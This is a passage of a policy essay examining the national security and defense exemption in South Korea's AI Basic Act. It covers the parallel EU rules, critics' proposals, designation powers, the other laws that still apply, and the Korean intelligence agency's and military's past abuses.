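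The Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion the same day in a second judgment, *Privacy International*. British law required telecom companies to pass bulk data to the security and intelligence agencies, and a British tribunal thought this lay outside EU law. The Court disagreed, as the barrister Christopher Knight (2020) explains. According to the Court's *Press Release No 123/20* (2020), which covers both cases, EU law rules out general and indiscriminate collection of this data even to protect national security, although a serious threat can justify an exception.

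Still, both cases were about how far existing EU privacy legislation reached. They don't clearly require legislators to make a new AI law reach equally far, and the court might well accept an express limit on the new law's scope. Vogiatzoglou makes a stronger argument that Article 2(3) can't stop other EU laws from applying. If an agency's AI uses personal data that an internet provider collected, she writes, EU data protection law and the Charter of Fundamental Rights still apply.

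Neither this case law nor the EU data protection law behind it binds South Korea. Korean critics would have to rely on their own constitution and data protection law, or on human rights treaties. Vogiatzoglou notes that a state's treaty obligations still apply to AI outside the Act. One of the treaties she mentions, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, also binds South Korea.

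Her other main argument, that national security and public security are hard to separate, applies much better to Korea. European law defines both by threats to society's fundamental interests. The court distinguishes them by how serious and specific the threat is, with public security covering the more general and permanent risks. But a developer selling software can't know which sort of threat its customer will use it against. ECNL similarly argues that developers will not distinguish between a system for investigating organized drug crime and one for investigating a bomb threat. Korean developers have the same problem, and the Act does not define national security.

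### What did the critics propose?

ECNL wanted to replace "military purposes" with a narrower phrase, covering operations with military or defense implications that military forces carry out under the EU's common foreign and security policy. It opposed any blanket exemption for national security and wanted states to have to show that an exemption was strictly necessary and proportionate, with EU law continuing to apply. Several digital rights groups, including the free expression group ARTICLE 19, endorsed the proposals. During the final negotiations, more than 60 organizations signed an open letter, published in Statewatch's *Civil society calls on legislators*. The letter asked for case-by-case assessment and for the rejection of the Council's national security amendment.

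Both documents cite Pegasus, spyware that its maker sold to governments. According to ECNL, it was nominally for national security, but governments allegedly also used and abused it in law enforcement. The open letter adds that some EU member states used it to spy on journalists and opposition politicians. This is strong evidence that governments misuse the security label, but weaker evidence that the AI Act would have prevented the misuse, since a government willing to spy illegally on its opponents might also ignore a rule on risk management.

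The governments argued that national security belongs to the member states and that international law is the better framework for military AI. Their argument prevailed and appears in recital 24. ECNL had replied that the AI Act does not regulate security policy, because its requirements mostly ensure that systems are accurate, robust and secure. That reply is convincing for the technical requirements but less so for the bans, because forbidding a spy agency to scrape faces from the internet does restrict how it works.

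The reply is stronger in South Korea, where the law has no bans. A duty to keep records or arrange human oversight would not have determined whom the NIS may watch. The Assembly could also adopt ECNL's case-by-case test without a dispute over its powers, although it would need to choose a body with access to classified material to apply it.

Vogiatzoglou doubts that the EU exclusion will matter much in practice. Security agencies often depend on commercial suppliers, and a supplier that also sells to the police must comply with the Act anyway. Building a separate version for security agencies may not be profitable. The Atlantic Council's defense-focused report *Second order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* (2025) likewise calls the boundaries of such exclusions "porous" at best, because civilian rules shape the market armies buy from.

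This is less reassuring in South Korea. Complying with the AI Basic Act costs less than complying with the EU AI Act, so civilian rules probably have less influence on what suppliers build. The government is also supporting an AI model specialized for defense, which could meet the "solely" test from the start.

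## What do critics fear, and how strong are their objections?

Korean digital rights groups have criticized drafts of the AI law since early 2023. On 31 October 2024, the Korean Progressive Network Jinbonet, the Institute for Digital Rights, People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, and the digital committee of Lawyers for a Democratic Society sent the National Assembly a detailed opinion on eleven pending bills. The four groups' paper, *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서* (2024), complained that the bills' lists of high-risk fields left out AI that military and intelligence agencies use for espionage, counterintelligence and operating weapons. It cited EU and American rules as models, but it was wrong about the EU, whose AI Act excludes such systems.

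The October paper contains no objection to an exemption. The groups reviewed the bills topic by topic and were unlikely to miss one, so the science committee probably added the clause when it merged the bills in November. Chang and colleagues also describe the clause as new in the committee's version.

A February 2025 study published by Jinbonet and the Institute for Digital Rights calls the exemption a "toxic provision". Most of the study's other criticisms are about the Act as a whole, such as its lack of banned practices and its weak penalties. Other critics have focused on the general balance between industry and rights. MLex's *South Korea's AI policy needs more balance, civil society groups say* (2025) reports a statement by five groups, and its *South Korea civil society submits comments on AI action plan* (2026) reports one by 17. The legal scholar Yang Seung-yeop (2025), in *한국 인공지능기본법의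 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, finds that the Act leans toward promoting industry. These broader complaints would still apply if the Assembly deleted Article 4(2). They also slightly weaken the case against the exemption, because a weaker Act has fewer requirements for exempt AI to avoid.

### Who gets to designate exempt AI?

The most specific objection came from the National Human Rights Commission, a state body that can investigate and make recommendations but cannot enforce them. It gave its opinion on the draft Enforcement Decree on 21 December 2025. Eight days later, more than a dozen groups endorsed that opinion in a joint statement, *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea’s recommendations* (2025). The signatories included the Democratic Legal Studies Association, an organization of legal academics.

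According to the statement, the draft allowed the director of the NIS, the defense minister and the head of the national police to designate AI as exempt. The Commission considered this power arbitrary and too broad. It wanted the government to restrict exemptions and have the National AI Strategy Committee deliberate on them.

This is a strong objection. The draft let agencies decide whether the law applied to AI in their own fields. Including the police is especially hard to reconcile with the Act, which lists biometric analysis for criminal investigations as high-impact. A police chief could take such a system out of the Act by designating it as national security AI. The system would still need to have a solely defense or security purpose, but the police chief would decide whether it did.

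The argument that only the agency knows what a classified system is for supports choosing a reviewer with security clearance, but it doesn't justify having no reviewer. The Strategy Committee would be an odd choice because it also promotes military AI. Chang Yeo-kyung, executive director of the Institute for Digital Rights, told the German political foundation Heinrich Böll Stiftung that MSIT runs the committee almost entirely and that very few of its members represent citizens or workers (*AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 1)*, June 2026 interview). The Commission had asked for human rights experts on the committee.

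It is unclear whether the final decree kept these designation powers. The groups were pessimistic. They complained that MSIT held an explanatory session two days after the comment period closed, and they suspected the session was mainly for industry.

### What is at stake?

In October 2024 the NIS announced that it had used AI facial recognition to identify a North Korean missile technician near the front in Ukraine. The man had appeared in a photograph with Kim Jong Un. Few South Koreans would object to that, but an agency could use the same technique to identify people at a demonstration in Seoul.

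*DEFENSE TECH NEWS & ISSUE* (2025), a newsletter from the defense technology center 미래국방 국가기술전략센터, reports on "Kill Web Matching", an AI "staff officer" intended to support continuous military decision-making. A kill web is a network of many sensors and weapons that commanders can combine as needed. Even if such a tool only gives advice, an officer with little time may accept its recommendation without much thought.

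Time pressure is likely to grow. Kwak Ki-ho, who heads the state defense AI institute, told an industry forum in July 2026 that the outcome of future wars will depend on how quickly forces connect data, make judgments and operate scattered weapons as one. Kwak called the military's adoption of AI a matter of survival (Jung Hyun-jung, 2026, *미래전 승패는 무기 아닌 데이터…국방 AX, 선택 아닌 생존의 문제*).

Nobody appears to have documented a misuse of AI that Article 4(2) exempts. But the Act has been in force for less than a year, and people under secret surveillance rarely find out they are being watched.

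### Is exempt AI unregulated until the separate law passes?

Chang and colleagues object that the government promised separate legislation with no certainty about when it would come. Almost two years later, the defense bill is still pending and there is no equivalent for intelligence AI. However, exempt AI is still subject to several older laws that apply whatever technology an agency uses.

South Korea's constitution protects privacy and the secrecy of communications, and it requires the armed forces to stay politically neutral. The state can restrict rights for national security, but only by statute and only as far as necessary. A person whose rights an agency violates can complain to the Constitutional Court, but the violation is difficult to prove.

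A civilian case shows how hard it can be to challenge a government AI system. The Justice Ministry planned an airport system that would recognize travelers' faces and track "abnormal" behavior, and contractors trained AI on about 170 million immigration records. Public criticism stopped the project. Campaigners also filed a constitutional complaint, but the state refused to confirm whether the complainants' data was among the records. In early 2026 the court dismissed the case because the project had ended, Chang says in Heinrich Böll Stiftung's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 2)*. Unlike these campaigners, the target of a secret NIS system probably would not know that the system existed.

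The NIS Act limits the agency to listed duties and makes political interference a crime. The National Assembly's Intelligence Committee examines the agency's budget and questions its director, mostly in closed session. That gives elected politicians some control over how the NIS uses AI. But the director can withhold important state secrets by giving a reason, and the NIS Act doesn't specifically require anyone to test an AI system for errors or bias.

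The Personal Information Protection Act comes closest to the AI Basic Act's protections. Under its Article 37-2, people can refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties, or demand an explanation of it. But Article 58 removes most of the law's protections, including these rights, from personal data that an agency collects or requests for national security analysis. The agency must still use as little data as it needs and keep it secure. The data protection law therefore protects people least from intelligence AI, which is also the AI most likely to be exempt from the AI Basic Act. It better protects a soldier's medical or personnel records, because the military does not collect them for intelligence analysis.

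International humanitarian law is the main outside constraint on weapons. South Korea is a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful. Each state does its own review and need not publish the result. South Korea has also backed the US-led 2023 political declaration on military AI and the Blueprint for Action from the 2024 summit it hosted in Seoul. Both call for responsible human use of military AI, but neither is binding or designed for civilian intelligence work.

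Korean procurement law also requires testing of new weapons, mainly to check that they meet military requirements. Early in 2026 the Defense Ministry drafted a decree, *방위사업법 시행령 일부개정령안* (2026), that would give its new assistant minister a seat on the committee overseeing defense acquisition. The assistant minister's job is to support the development and use of AI and other advanced technology, so the seat would do more to promote adoption than to add independent scrutiny.

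The Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization is less familiar but could do more. It governs the state's use of digital technology, including in national defense and security, and its Article 60 allows MSIT to set minimum safety measures, including emergency shutdown. Chang and colleagues found no sign that the ministry had set any by February 2025.

The first objection therefore holds in a narrower form. Other laws still apply to exempt AI, but they contain no general equivalent of Article 34's duties for high-impact AI.

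### Could the Act have covered it and let a special law take over?

Chang and colleagues propose keeping defense and security AI inside the AI Basic Act and passing special laws where these fields need different rules. Article 5 already allows this by giving precedence to special provisions in other laws, as Kim Hyun noted in the December 2024 debate.

Suppose the Act covered an AI diagnostic tool in a military hospital, and a later defense law allowed its supplier to keep the risk management plan secret. The supplier would still have to manage risks, arrange human oversight and keep records, because the defense law would change only the publication requirement. If Article 4(2) instead exempts the tool, the supplier has none of the Act's duties, and the defense law would need to create every safeguard itself.

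Article 5 also requires later AI laws to fit the Act's purpose, which includes protecting human rights and dignity. The Defense Ministry could argue that this requirement does not apply to a law on exempt AI, because Article 4(2) excludes that AI from the entire Act. The exemption may therefore also remove a standard lawmakers could use to judge the Defense AI Act.

The best argument against the critics' proposal is that the Act's publication and inspection rules would have applied to some secret systems until a special law passed. But the Assembly could have dealt with that by exempting defense AI for a limited time, such as two years, instead of indefinitely.

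A deadline for applying the Act to its suppliers would also have given the Defense Ministry a strong reason to negotiate tailored safeguards with the Assembly. Under the exemption, the ministry can wait for a law that suits it.

Lawmakers have shown little interest in the critics' alternative. They proposed nine amendments to the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026 (Ahn Se-jun, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). One would let the state designate and manage AI models that seriously threaten national security. Another would make public institutions review the security of AI before using it and control its access to their systems. None of the amendments Ahn describes would narrow the exemption, so the two on security would not apply to exempt AI.

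### Can the NIS and the military restrain themselves?

Chang and colleagues doubt that anyone could control misuse of AI by the NIS or the military. They refer to the NIS's history of rights violations and political interference, and to the military's role in martial law. They don't describe particular cases, but the record supports them.

In 1990 Yoon Seok-yang, a private in the Defense Security Command, revealed floppy disks of files the military had compiled on civilians. The case led to South Korea's first lawsuit over personal information privacy, and in 1998 the Supreme Court recognized citizens' rights over their personal data, as Heinrich Böll Stiftung's interview recounts. Before the 2012 presidential election, NIS agents posted comments online to help the conservative candidate. The courts later sent the agency's former director, Won Sei-hoon, to prison.

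In April 2025, the Constitutional Court removed Yoon Suk Yeol from office over his declaration of martial law the previous December. It found that his defense minister had told the military counterintelligence commander to locate 14 people, including the Assembly's speaker and party leaders, so that they could be arrested if necessary. The commander then asked a deputy director of the NIS to help find them. Kim Yong-min had raised this kind of tracking in the Judiciary Committee, though the court did not find that anyone had used AI for it.

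Defenders of the current system can reply that the law eventually worked in all three cases. Courts recognized a new right, imprisoned a spy chief and removed a president. In 2020 the Assembly also rewrote the NIS Act, ending the agency's power to investigate espionage and similar crimes from 2024 and leaving that work to the police. But the 1990 files became public only because a soldier leaked them, and the deputy director's testimony was important evidence about the 2024 tracking. The safeguards depended on insiders who were willing to talk, and a largely automated system might have fewer such people.

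This is a convincing argument for outside oversight, but a weaker one for applying the AI Basic Act. The NIS would often be a user under the Act and so would have no duties. A contractor's risk management plan would not have stopped a president who was prepared to send soldiers into parliament. The Act might have helped investigators afterwards, since it requires suppliers of high-impact AI to keep records.

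### What do people harmed by exempt AI lose?

People harmed by exempt AI lose both the explanation that Article 3 promises and the Act's complaint route.

Losing the explanation matters less. Chang, whose institute campaigned for explanations, told Heinrich Böll Stiftung that the Act still doesn't specify how people can obtain a meaningful one or challenge a decision. The four groups had also warned in their October 2024 opinion that someone profiled by investigators might never know that AI was involved. Without knowing about a decision, that person couldn't ask for the reasons behind it.

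There is also good reason to refuse some requests for an explanation, because telling a suspected spy why software flagged him would show him what to avoid. This reason applies to live investigations and secret methods, but it does not justify refusing to tell a conscript why medical software judged him fit to serve.

The complaint route could be more useful, because MSIT can investigate a complaint and demand documents. In the airport case, complainants could not get the records they needed to show that the project had affected them. An outside investigator might have obtained those records. But this protection may have gaps even for AI that the Act covers. According to the joint statement of December 2025, the Human Rights Commission objected that the draft decree created exceptions to MSIT's investigations that the Act did not authorize.

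People harmed by exempt AI can still complain to the Human Rights Commission, which has had a dedicated officer for military cases since 2022. The Commission can investigate, but the military does not have to follow its recommendations. Its influence on AI policy has also been limited. Chang and colleagues report that the Assembly ignored its 2023 advice to add human rights impact assessments to the AI bill.

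Article 20 of the General Act on Public Administration prohibits authorities from fully automating administrative decisions that involve discretion. If judging a conscript's fitness involves discretion, the military cannot leave it entirely to software. But if an officer approved the software's recommendation after a brief look, the decision would no longer be fully automated. The conscript would then also lose the right to an explanation under Article 37-2 of the data protection law. If the decree exempted the software, he would have no right to one under the AI Basic Act either.
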